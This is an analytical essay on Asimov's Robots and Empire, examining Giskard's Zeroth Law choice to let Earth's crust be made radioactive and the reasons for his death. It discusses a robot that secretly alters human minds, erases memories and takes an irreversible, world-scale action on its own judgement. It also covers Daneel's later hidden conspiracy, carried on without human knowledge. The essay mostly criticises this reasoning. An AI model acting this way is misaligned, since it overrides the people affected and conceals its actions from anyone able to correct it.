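The compact nuclear intensifier that the party took from Solaria is a weapon that, according to Fandom, makes fusion reactors overload and explode. When Daneel learns that Amadiro's plan seems to involve intensifiers, he supposes that the Aurorans want to blow up Earth's fusion reactors. But Earth uses little fusion power. Quintana, the energy official, explains that early experiences with fission put its people off nuclear power in general. The robots have to find something else on Earth for an intensifier to act on, and they finally think of the planet's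 crust, which is much richer in uranium and thorium than the crusts of other planets.

Both metals decay so slowly that most rock gives off very little radiation. Half of any quantity of ordinary uranium takes about 4.5 billion years to decay, and thorium takes about three times as long. If a machine made them decay a thousand times faster, the ground would give off a thousand times as much radiation and could do so for millions of years. No real device can do this to a planet. The plan is to ruin the whole Earth. Acting on "uranium stockpiles", as Stoskopf describes, would contaminate only the places where people store uranium.

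Mandamus introduced the idea to Amadiro with a Latin message, quoted on TV Tropes, saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Mandamus needed robots to build the machines, so Amadiro sent humaniform ones to Earth from storage. They had been made about a century and a half earlier to prepare new planets for Spacers, who then refused to use them. The First Law evidently didn't stop the robots from doing the work, perhaps because nobody told them what the machines were for.

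Mandamus and Amadiro agree on the machines but not on how fast they should work. Mandamus wants the process to take 150 to 200 years, so that nobody suspects the Spacers and people have time to leave. Amadiro wants it to take about a tenth of that, or 15 to 20 years. Fandom attributes Amadiro's impatience to typical Spacer individualism, since he can't bear the thought of anyone else destroying Earth.

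### What happens at Three Mile Island

When Daneel and Giskard arrive, Amadiro is threatening Mandamus with a blaster to get the faster setting. Giskard acts on Amadiro's mind to knock him out and erase his memory of what has happened, which ends the fast plan.

Mandamus still has the machines ready to start, and he gains a little time by arguing for the slow setting. He says both sides will benefit, because the Spacers will no longer feel threatened by Earth and the Settlers will no longer be held back by their reverence for it. According to Fandom, however, he privately expects the Settlers to break up and grow weaker without the planet they all look to.

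Giskard decides that the outcome Mandamus has described is the more likely one. He lets Mandamus switch on the intensifiers, at the 150-year setting according to TV Tropes, and then erases Mandamus's memory as well. Giskard is not certain he is right, and the doubt destroys him soon afterwards.

Giskard accepts an argument from Mandamus, who doesn't believe it and has every reason to say whatever will keep a robot from stopping him. The argument could still be right, but Mandamus has studied the plan for years and expects it to do the opposite of what Giskard wants. Giskard's own theory of how large populations behave is very new. He got a first hint of it on Baleyworld, where he found crowds surprisingly easy to sway, and he developed it only on Earth, where he could observe people in great numbers.

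### Giskard's argument

The Asimov Wiki article *R. Giskard Reventlov* says Giskard concluded that "a long, slow death" for Earth would be best for humanity, since it would force people to expand into the Galaxy. His reasoning is roughly that attachment to Earth is holding humanity back, and that if the planet dies slowly, its people can leave. He expects that they and the Settlers will then spread much farther and build a vigorous Galactic Empire.

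The claim about attachment has some merit. A Settler who thinks of Earth as holy may not want to live so far away that he could never visit. This reluctance would hardly matter while the Settler worlds were all fairly close to Earth, but it might matter a great deal when the next empty planet was on the other side of the Galaxy.

However, the Settlers had been spreading for nearly two centuries while still revering Earth, and fast enough to frighten Amadiro into this plot. The Spacers are an even stronger counterexample to Giskard's reasoning. They feel no reverence for Earth, yet they stopped after settling fifty planets because they were comfortable and had robots to look after them. People can lose interest in new worlds without loving Earth, so taking Earth away won't necessarily keep them interested.

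The timetable looks better for Giskard. If Earth has eight billion people, moving them all in 150 years would take about 146,000 departures a day, or one thousand-passenger ship every ten minutes. A civilisation with many ships and many worlds might manage that, though it would be a huge effort. On Amadiro's timetable it would have to move about 1.5 million people a day. Earthpeople are also short-lived, so nobody alive when the machines start will still be alive 150 years later. If families had fewer children as conditions got worse, there would be fewer people to move.

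But each of Giskard's first two claims makes the other less likely. The more people love Earth, the more of them will stay when they should leave. If their attachment is weak enough for all of them to leave without resistance, it probably wasn't holding humanity back very much.

Another problem is that Giskard's knowledge of emigrants' vigour comes mainly from the Settlers, whose ancestors chose to go, some after training themselves to live in the open. Earth's people have been free to emigrate for two centuries, so many of those still there prefer to stay. Giskard can't assume that they will make equally good pioneers when radiation drives them out. Their grandchildren might, since they will grow up on a new world and know nothing else.

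The later novels contain the Galactic Empire he hoped for, with people on an enormous number of planets. As Clarke complained, though, its people grow placid, and the Empire eventually falls.

### Working out when he would be right

A small invented calculation shows what Giskard needs to know. Let *B* be the benefit if humanity succeeds in spreading through the Galaxy, and *H* the harm that irradiating Earth does. Let *p* be the chance of success with the irradiation and *q* the chance without it. On average, letting Mandamus go ahead is worth *pB* − *H*, and stopping him is worth *qB*. Giskard should let him go ahead only if

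(*p* − *q*)*B* > *H*.

Suppose *B* = 100, *H* = 10 and *p* = 0.9. If humanity has an even chance of spreading without the irradiation (*q* = 0.5), the left side is 40, four times the harm, so Giskard is right. If *q* is 0.85, the left side is only 5, and he should stop Mandamus. With these figures, the answer changes at *q* = 0.8.

Giskard's decision therefore depends largely on the chance that humanity would have settled the galaxy without his help, and he has little evidence for estimating it. The Settlers' progress so far suggests that the chance is high, but the Spacers' decline suggests that successful colonists may stop expanding after a few centuries, which would make it lower.

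Giskard can't be sure of *p* either, because Mandamus may be right that the Settlers will collapse. Suppose Giskard is 75% confident in his own forecast, and the chance of success is 0.9 if he is right and 0.3 if Mandamus is. Then *p* is 0.75 overall, and Giskard should go ahead only if *q* is below 0.65.

The formula also assumes that humanity either spreads through the Galaxy or doesn't. But humanity might spread in either case, and the irradiation would then only make it happen sooner. If the Settler worlds had a billion people and doubled their population every century, taking in eight billion from Earth would put them about 320 years ahead. Asimov's future history runs for well over ten thousand years after this, so three centuries are worth rather little. Giskard's decision is justified only if losing Earth permanently changes the Settlers' outlook, which is the part of his forecast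 with the least evidence.

### Whether he could have stopped both plans

Nothing in the summaries of the scene suggests that Giskard was unable to stop Mandamus, and he had just dealt with Amadiro, who was armed. The risk of damaging Mandamus's mind doesn't explain the decision, because Giskard erased Mandamus's memory anyway. Erasing it a few minutes earlier, before the machines were running, would have been no worse for Mandamus and would have saved Earth.

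Giskard also had a gentler way to get people to leave Earth. He had been encouraging emigration for two centuries, and it was working, if slowly. Earth had sent out enough colonists to overtake the Spacers, though Giskard could reply that most of Earth's people were still there.

The best alternative was probably to wait. If Giskard had stopped both men and left the machines switched off, he and Daneel could have watched the Settlers for another fifty years and reconsidered if the expansion stalled. The delay would have done very little harm on the timescale he was thinking about, and he would have learned much more about *q* before making the crust radioactive, which he couldn't undo.

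There were some reasons not to wait. Another Auroran might have found the machines and chosen the fast setting. The robots might not have known how to operate them without Mandamus, though Giskard had once taken highly technical knowledge from Fastolfe's mind and might have done so again. Giskard may also have felt that he was running out of time, since what he had done to Amadiro had already strained his brain. But these are reasons to dismantle the machines or leave the decision to Daneel, and they don't show that Earth had to start becoming uninhabitable that day.

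### The people who stayed

In *Pebble in the Sky* (1950), set thousands of years after these events, the descendants of those who stayed on Earth live in the areas where radiation is low. The planet is so poor that the law requires the killing of anyone who can't work and, with a few exceptions, everyone who reaches sixty. People on other worlds despise Earth's people. NetMassimo's review of the novel, *Pebble in the Sky by Isaac Asimov* (2012), suggests that the radioactivity may have caused civilisation on Earth to collapse and its historical records to be lost.

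Giskard couldn't have foreseen all this, but he could have foreseen that some people would be too ill, too poor or too devoted to Earth to leave. The Zeroth Law doesn't excuse him from looking after them, because the amended First Law lets a robot leave someone in danger only when protecting that person would harm humanity. Finding a sick woman a place on a ship would not have kept the Settlers at home. So even if Giskard was right to let Earth become radioactive, he still owed its people all the help compatible with that decision, such as a warning, a date, enough ships and provision for those who stayed.

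Giskard made this help harder to give by erasing both men's memories. People on Earth would notice the radiation rising, but they wouldn't know the cause, how bad it would get or how long they had. Mandamus's slow setting gives people time to leave, but they could use that time much better if they knew about it.

Giskard had a serious reason for secrecy, since Earth and the Settlers might have gone to war with the Spacers if they had learned the truth. A war could have killed more people than a badly organised evacuation. But he could have told only Quintana, who had just helped the robots work out where to look. As an official, she could have begun planning without telling the public whose fault it was.

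Nobody on Earth had any say in Giskard's decision. Earth's people would almost certainly have voted no, and Giskard could object that a vote would have been unfair to the people of the future Empire, who stood to gain most and couldn't take part. But asking Earth's people would still have been useful, because he needs to know *H*, and they knew far better than he did what losing Earth would mean to them. Asking the Settlers would have been useful too, because they were going to lose the place they revered most, and Asimov's robots count distress as harm.

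Giskard's earlier interventions had mostly helped people do what they were already inclined to do. Here he helps drive billions of people and their descendants from their homes. David Langford, reviewing the novel in *White Dwarf* in 1987, took the Zeroth Law to mean roughly that the end justifies the means, and complained that Asimov "doesn't even seem mildly worried" by this. The complaint is a little harsh, since Giskard dies of doubt about his decision, but it is fairer when applied to the treatment of Earth's people, whose views hardly come into the argument.

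The people who stayed also became a danger to everyone else. In *Pebble in the Sky*, fanatics on Earth prepare a virus to kill or subjugate the rest of the Empire in revenge for its treatment of them, and the heroes only narrowly stop them. A robot estimating how much a radioactive Earth would harm humanity would have to include the chance of something like this.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Mandamus switches on the intensifiers, and Giskard only lets him. Most people think pushing someone into a river is worse than failing to pull him out. Asimov's later robots broadly agree, though their rule, as Clarke quotes it, includes the condition "all things being reasonably equal".

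This does little to justify Giskard's decision under the First Law, because the inaction clause forbids him to let people come to harm when he can prevent it. The rule about active harm could help him if he had to hurt one person to save another. But stopping Mandamus meant altering one man's memory, which Giskard did anyway, while letting him continue exposed a whole planet to radiation. These harms are not reasonably equal, so only the Zeroth Law could permit Giskard to let Mandamus continue.

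Counting passive harm for less might still help with the Zeroth Law. If harm that a robot does counts *k* times as much as harm it allows, the condition becomes

(*p* − *q*)*B* > *kH*

when the robot itself does the harm. With the earlier figures and *q* = 0.5, the left side is 40 and *H* is 10, so Giskard could go ahead for any *k* below 4. If *k* were 5, he would have to stop Mandamus if he was doing the harm, but not if he was only allowing it.

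Giskard seems to have done more than allow Earth to become radioactive. His role resembles that of a robot that finds two arsonists arguing in the basement of a block of flats. One wants to burn the building down at once, and the other wants to give the tenants an hour. The robot knocks out the impatient one, listens to the other, stands aside while he lights the fire, and then makes both men forget where they have been. The tenants would still blame the robot, even though it didn't light the fire.

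Giskard removed the one person who was preventing Mandamus from using the slow setting. He also saved Earth from the fast setting, so things would have been much worse if he had never come to Three Mile Island. But when he made his decision, Amadiro was unconscious and the machines were still off. He made things worse compared with what he could easily have done at that moment. Afterwards he erased Mandamus's memory, which was certainly an action. Mandamus might otherwise have regretted what he had done, or told someone, and people might then have been able to turn the machines off.

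The inaction clause applies to Daneel as well. He stands by with Giskard and then survives for thousands of years. If the machines can be stopped once they have started, he allows Earth's people to come to harm every day for the next century and a half. He has plenty of time to see whether the Settlers are spreading as Giskard predicted, and to shut the machines down if the Settlers are already doing well enough.

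### Why Asimov needed a radioactive Earth

Asimov had already used a radioactive Earth in all three of his early Empire novels, *Pebble in the Sky*, *The Stars, Like Dust* (1951) and *The Currents of Space* (1952). Asimov Reviews, a site devoted to his books, says that all three blame a nuclear war, which many people expected in the early 1950s. *The Stars, Like Dust* does say outright that there was a war, but *Pebble in the Sky* never really explains the cause.

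Radioactive decay rates support the critics who objected to nuclear war as the explanation for Earth's radioactivity. Most of the radioactive material from bombs fades quickly. Caesium-137 is one of the longer-lasting dangerous substances in fallout, but half of it decays in about 30 years, and only about a thousandth is left after 300. If caesium were still making the ground dangerous after three centuries, the ground would have been about a thousand times as radioactive just after the war, and nobody would have survived to have descendants there. Uranium and thorium in the crust don't raise this problem, because they last for billions of years and their radioactivity barely changes over a few centuries.

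By the 1980s Asimov accepted that the nuclear war made no sense. He couldn't take the radioactivity out of *Pebble in the Sky*, since the plot depends on it, so he gave it a new cause. NetMassimo reports that Asimov explained the war as a misconception that arose because historical archives had been lost. This fits *Robots and Empire* quite well. If Giskard erased the memories of the only two people who knew the real cause, later historians on Earth would have had to guess, and nuclear war would have been a natural explanation.

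Ansible's *Dangerous Thoughts*, a spoof, calls the new cause an "unlikely mechanism" and presents it as a bluff. In this version, the real cause was large numbers of robots thinking hard, because their positronic brains give off harmful rays.

Asimov had already connected a radioactive Earth with emigration in *The End of Eternity* (1955), in which an organisation of time travellers keeps altering history for humanity's good. According to *Hacker Perspective*, a page on a personal website, the last alteration moves the discovery of nuclear energy from the 30th century to the 20th and leaves Earth's crust slightly radioactive. The page links this with humanity's departure from Earth and with Daneel's later account of it.

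Asimov couldn't let Amadiro make the whole planet uninhabitable in 15 or 20 years, because people are still living on Earth in his earlier novel *Pebble in the Sky*. The slow plan therefore had to succeed, but continuity with the earlier books didn't require Giskard to agree to it. Asimov could have had the robots reach Three Mile Island an hour too late, and Earth would still have become radioactive.

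## Why the decision destroys Giskard

The conflict between the Laws destroys Giskard's brain only after he has let Mandamus start the machines. In most of Asimov's stories, such a conflict disables a robot while it is still deciding what to do.

### How conflict damages a positronic brain

The conflict in "Runaround" (1942) is mild. Speedy, a robot caught between an order and a danger, circles a selenium pool on Mercury, talking nonsense, quoting Gilbert and Sullivan and acting drunk. Powell and Donovan, the men who sent him, need the selenium to keep their life support running. They put oxalic acid, which can destroy him, in his path to strengthen his Third Law potential and drive him home, but he only changes his route.

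A simple invented formula shows why. Suppose the order pulls Speedy forward with a constant strength *O*, and the danger pushes him back with strength *D*/*r*² at distance *r*. The two balance at

*r* = √(*D*/*O*).

Doubling the danger makes the circle about 41% wider, but Speedy keeps going round it. Powell finally risks his life by walking out into the heat. The First Law is much stronger than either of the other potentials, so Speedy comes to rescue him. Speedy's recovery shows that a deadlock can paralyse a brain without ruining it.

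Other conflicts do lasting damage. In *The Naked Sun* (1957), Daneel explains that going against one Law to support another overloads some circuits in a robot's brain, which is the nearest a robot comes to pain. So a robot can suffer even when it does what the Laws require, and a bad enough overload is fatal. Asimov's robots can also collapse when they discover that they have unknowingly broken the First Law. This is closer to Giskard's case, because the damage follows the act.

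In a passage from *The Robots of Dawn* (1983) that Clarke quotes, a robot has received two contradictory orders of roughly equal strength. Roboticists call this kind of roblock, or mental freeze-out, "an equipotential of contradiction on the second level", meaning the level of the Second Law. There is always some way to set up a contradiction, however subtle the brain, which is in the novel's words "a fundamental truth of mathematics", so better design can make freeze-out rarer but can't rule it out.

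The gunman who fires at Giskard on Earth is an advanced humaniform robot, and two conflicting orders destroy him. According to TV Tropes, his captors order him to reveal where he came from, but he already has an order to keep it secret. He says part of the place's name before his brain fails beyond repair.

### Why choosing at random does not save Giskard

Advanced robots have one protection against deadlock, which is to pick at random between equal harms. The rule, as Clarke quotes it, applies only if the robot judges the options to be "precisely equal misery-producers", and the robot then follows its choice "unquestioningly".

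If a robot can reach only one of two drowning swimmers and can't tell them apart, it can follow a rule such as going to the one on the left, and the rule spares it from wondering about the other. But if it goes left because it believes that swimmer is a surgeon who will save hundreds of lives, its reason may be false. If it later learns that the surgeon was probably the other swimmer, the rule no longer spares it from wondering, because it never thought the options were equal.

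Giskard is in much the same position. He thinks that letting Mandamus continue is better for humanity than stopping him, so he has no tie to break. He also can't follow his decision unquestioningly, because it depends on a forecast he still has doubts about. If he had thought the two outcomes exactly equal, a random choice might have saved his brain, and it would have had an even chance of saving Earth.

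Robots act under uncertainty all the time, so uncertainty alone can't be what kills Giskard. In a discussion on Usenet, an early network of internet discussion groups, Seiler argued that almost anything a robot does near people carries some risk, so a robot that refused every risk would be of little use (Seiler and Breton, 1993). He thought a well-tuned positronic brain should refuse to fire bullets calculated to miss someone by a microscopic distance, but accept tasks below "some threshold of danger". In his view, a robot could even commit involuntary manslaughter. Giskard had accepted small risks to people's minds for two centuries without harm to himself, but at Three Mile Island he accepts a large risk of being wrong about all of humanity.

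### The strain of stopping Amadiro

Giskard's decline begins when he alters Amadiro's mind. The First Law normally allows him to make only tiny, harmless changes to a mind, and TV Tropes points out that the danger increases when a change opposes what the person is thinking. Most of his earlier adjustments strengthened feelings people already had. But Amadiro has wanted to defeat Earth for two centuries and is minutes away from doing it. To stop him, Giskard has to act against the strongest purpose in Amadiro's mind, and the effort endangers his own brain.

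But Giskard has good First Law reasons for doing it. Mandamus has locked the intensifiers with his fingerprint, and Amadiro is threatening to kill him and use his finger. A robot must try to prevent a murder it sees about to happen, even without a Zeroth Law. The fast setting would also kill millions of people on Earth. The First Law therefore gives Giskard reasons both for and against acting, and the Zeroth Law adds to the reasons for acting, which are already stronger. Giskard can also see at once that he has succeeded, since Mandamus is alive and Amadiro is unconscious.

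If Giskard had stopped there, he might have survived with a damaged brain. The novel leaves this unclear because he goes straight on to Mandamus, and the strain of the second decision adds to the strain of the first.

### The strain of letting Mandamus continue

Once Amadiro is unconscious, nobody in the room is in danger. The First Law now gives Giskard an overwhelming reason to keep the machines off, because they will harm real people on Earth, where he is standing. Only the Zeroth Law supports letting them run, and the expected benefit is a Galactic Empire that may never exist.

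Giskard is failing quickly as he explains himself to Daneel. In a passage from the Spanish translation on Goodreads, he repeats his forecast of a Galactic Empire and says that the robots had to make it possible. He then pauses and adds, in a weaker voice, "Robots and Empire".

Some invented numbers can show how Giskard is able to act but not survive it. Suppose the First Law pushes against the irradiation with a strength of 100. The Zeroth Law would push for it with a strength of 160 if Giskard were certain of his forecast, and with proportionately less if he were not. At 75% confidence, its strength is 120, so he lets Mandamus go ahead. The net push is only 20, but to follow it he has to override the whole 100. By contrast, when Robbie knocked the breath out of a girl to save her from a tractor, he might have overridden a strength of 1 with one of 1,000.

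Giskard's confidence can also change after he acts, while the harm to Earth stays the same. If he reconsiders and his confidence drops to 60%, the Zeroth Law potential falls to 96, and the stronger potential now opposes what he has already done. He would be like a robot that discovers it has broken the First Law, except that he could never be sure he had been wrong, and with a little more confidence he would think he had been right after all.

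One TV Tropes page gives two causes for Giskard's death. According to one entry, his brain shuts down because he isn't sure whether he has done harm or good, and according to another, he dies from the strain of harming a human being. Both are probably true, because the harm gives the First Law its strength and his uncertainty weakens the Zeroth Law, the only thing that could outweigh it.

The amended First Law excuses harm that a robot must permit in order to obey the Zeroth Law. Under a literal reading, a robot who was right to let Earth become radioactive has broken no Law and should not suffer for it. But Giskard can use this exception only if he knows that saving Earth would harm humanity, and he is not sure that it would. His circuits also still hold the old First Law, and he knows the new wording only as an argument that he never entirely accepted.

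Giskard gives his answer at the end. Daneel begs him to recover and tells him that by the Zeroth Law he has done right. Giskard replies, barely intelligibly, that he is not certain. He says the other view may be correct, and the Spacers may triumph and then decay themselves, leaving the Galaxy empty. He doesn't mention Amadiro's injured mind or the people of Earth. Their suffering may still be what overloads him, but he speaks only of his uncertainty about whether it will be worth it.

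### What Giskard leaves to Daneel

By this time Giskard can't stand, though he can still speak. He tells Daneel that he has adjusted him to detect and control minds, then gives him the last pathways in a language of symbols. Daneel feels them fall into place as he listens. When Giskard finishes, Daneel can sense the minds of Mandamus, Amadiro and Giskard near him.

Giskard also tells Daneel to have the two Aurorans sent home, to be careful with his new powers, and to examine himself each time he uses them. Daneel should use the Zeroth Law, but not to justify needless harm to individuals, because the First Law is almost as important. He should also help supervise the removal of Earth's people over the coming decades and, if he can, find out where the Solarians have gone.

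So Giskard does provide for the people he has condemned to leave, but only through a single robot who must work in secret. His advice about the Laws is also milder than Daneel's original version. Under a strict ranking, even a slight harm to humanity outweighs any harm to a person. If the First Law is "almost as important", a slight harm to humanity might not justify killing someone. Giskard seems to be telling Daneel to treat the two Laws as potentials of nearly equal strength. This would protect individuals better, but would also produce more of the close conflicts that are killing Giskard.

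The word "needless" is harder to apply. To know whether a harm is needless, Daneel has to know what would happen without it, and Giskard is dying because he couldn't find that out. The advice would still rule out some harms, such as wiping a politician's memory when calming him down would be enough to get him to change a policy.

The novel gives several possible reasons why Daneel can carry on. He stated the Zeroth Law himself and has accepted it for longer than Giskard. He remembers Baley's instruction not to let the loss of a single thread distract him from the tapestry. He has not altered Amadiro's mind or given Mandamus permission, so his brain is undamaged. His certainty may matter most, because he tells Giskard that the decision was right, and a robot who believes this has much less to weigh against the Zeroth Law.

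TV Tropes offers a simpler explanation for Daneel's survival, that Giskard uses his last moments to reprogram him to comply fully with the Zeroth Law as well as to give him psychic powers. But when Giskard describes what he has done, he mentions only the detection and control of minds, and he tells Daneel to use the Zeroth Law with care. Giskard also had so little confidence in the law himself that he could hardly have given Daneel complete confidence in it.

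Whatever the reason, Daneel survives for about 20,000 years. He begins the novel as the property of one woman on Aurora and is alone "and with a Galaxy to care for" in its final sentence, which Quotewise's *Daneel rose. He was alone* reproduces.

### Proof, price or safeguard

Giskard's death shows at most that the harm to individuals can be too great for a particular robot's brain to bear. It doesn't prove that no robot can obey the Zeroth Law, even though Giskard is the first to use the law for something really serious and dies within minutes, and Daneel later admits that he could never decide what injures humanity. This is only one death, and Giskard only half believed in the law. The gunman on Earth died from trying to obey two orders, and nobody would conclude from this that robots can't obey the Second Law. The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" also break the First Law for humanity's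 good without any sign of damage, though, as SF Encyclopedia puts it, only for "very small values" of harm. A robot can evidently act for humanity when the harm to individuals is small.

Giskard's death is not evidence that his choice was right or wrong. His brain could respond only to what he believed at Three Mile Island, so he would have died in the same way if the Settlers had collapsed a century later. The most natural way to read the scene as a story is still that he chose correctly and died for it, because he takes the guilt on himself, Daneel tells him he was right, and the Empire he hoped for comes into being.

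The breakdown could also be a safeguard that stops robots from harming people on a guess. Asimov had suggested something like this in his first robot story, in which a robot would become inoperable long before its First Law could fail. Of the three views, this fits the mechanism best, because the First Law potential in Giskard's brain keeps opposing the harm even after he finds an argument for it. The strain increases as the harm gets worse and his evidence gets weaker.

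It is a poor safeguard, though, because it acts too late. Giskard's brain fails when the machines are already running, and he has time to pass on his powers, so his death doesn't stop robots from adjusting people's minds. The safeguard also responds to doubt, not error. Landaree, the overseer on Solaria, attacked D. G. without hesitation because she was sure that he wasn't human. A robot with complete faith in a false forecast would be more likely to survive than Giskard, who knew that he might be wrong.

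Unfortunately, Giskard's doubts about the Zeroth Law kill him, and the more confident Daneel takes over from him. If many robots tried to follow the law, the cautious ones would tend to break down, and after a few centuries the survivors would mostly be the ones who didn't worry. Giskard's advice to Daneel to examine himself is some protection against this, but Daneel has to remember it on his own, since forgetting it wouldn't damage his brain.

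### Langford's complaint

In his January 1987 column in *White Dwarf*, a games magazine, David Langford complained that the Zeroth Law lets the end justify the means and that Asimov seems untroubled by this. He also observed in the review that Asimov "always perks up when chopping logic with the Three Laws". *The Complete Critical Assembly* (2015) collects Langford's columns.

Langford's objection to *Robots and Empire* is moral, and he didn't mind the logical reasoning itself. In a 1985 review of *The Robots of Dawn*, reprinted in *Short Langford Reviews*, he complained that Asimov repeats the Three Laws so often "that they seem like thirty", but he called the central puzzle about a ruined robot mind "quite legitimate, fair and clever". It does little harm if an author cares mainly about whether the reasoning works in a puzzle about one broken robot, but the reasoning in the sequel ends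 with a whole planet becoming uninhabitable.

Giskard's death suggests that Asimov had some worry about the law, and Langford's short review gives him no credit for it. Giskard acts on the law and dies in doubt, after warning Daneel against needless harm. An author who saw no problem with the law could have let both robots survive, satisfied with their decision.

However, Giskard's doubt doesn't fully answer Langford, because it concerns only whether the plan will work. He worries that the Spacers may win and that the Galaxy may end up empty. He never asks whether driving billions of people from their homes without telling them why would be acceptable if the plan worked, so someone who firmly believed that the end justifies the means could have the same last thoughts.

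In the later history, people spread across the Galaxy and found the Empire, much as Giskard predicted, so a reader who knows the other books may conclude that he needn't have worried. TV Tropes classes the plot against Earth as an inverted "final solution" because it turns out to have "a positive effect on its target". Langford feared the novel would encourage this conclusion, which is also too generous to Giskard, since people might have founded the Empire anyway.

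Daneel continues to use the same means after Giskard's death. Ansible's spoof about robot brains mocks Asimov's explanation for the long absence of robots as a "somewhat discreditable theory of galaxy-wide conspiracy and mind control". In the novels, Daneel is the chief conspirator and uses the powers that Giskard gave him. Giskard warned him about needless harm, but no human knows enough about what Daneel is doing to remind him of the warning.
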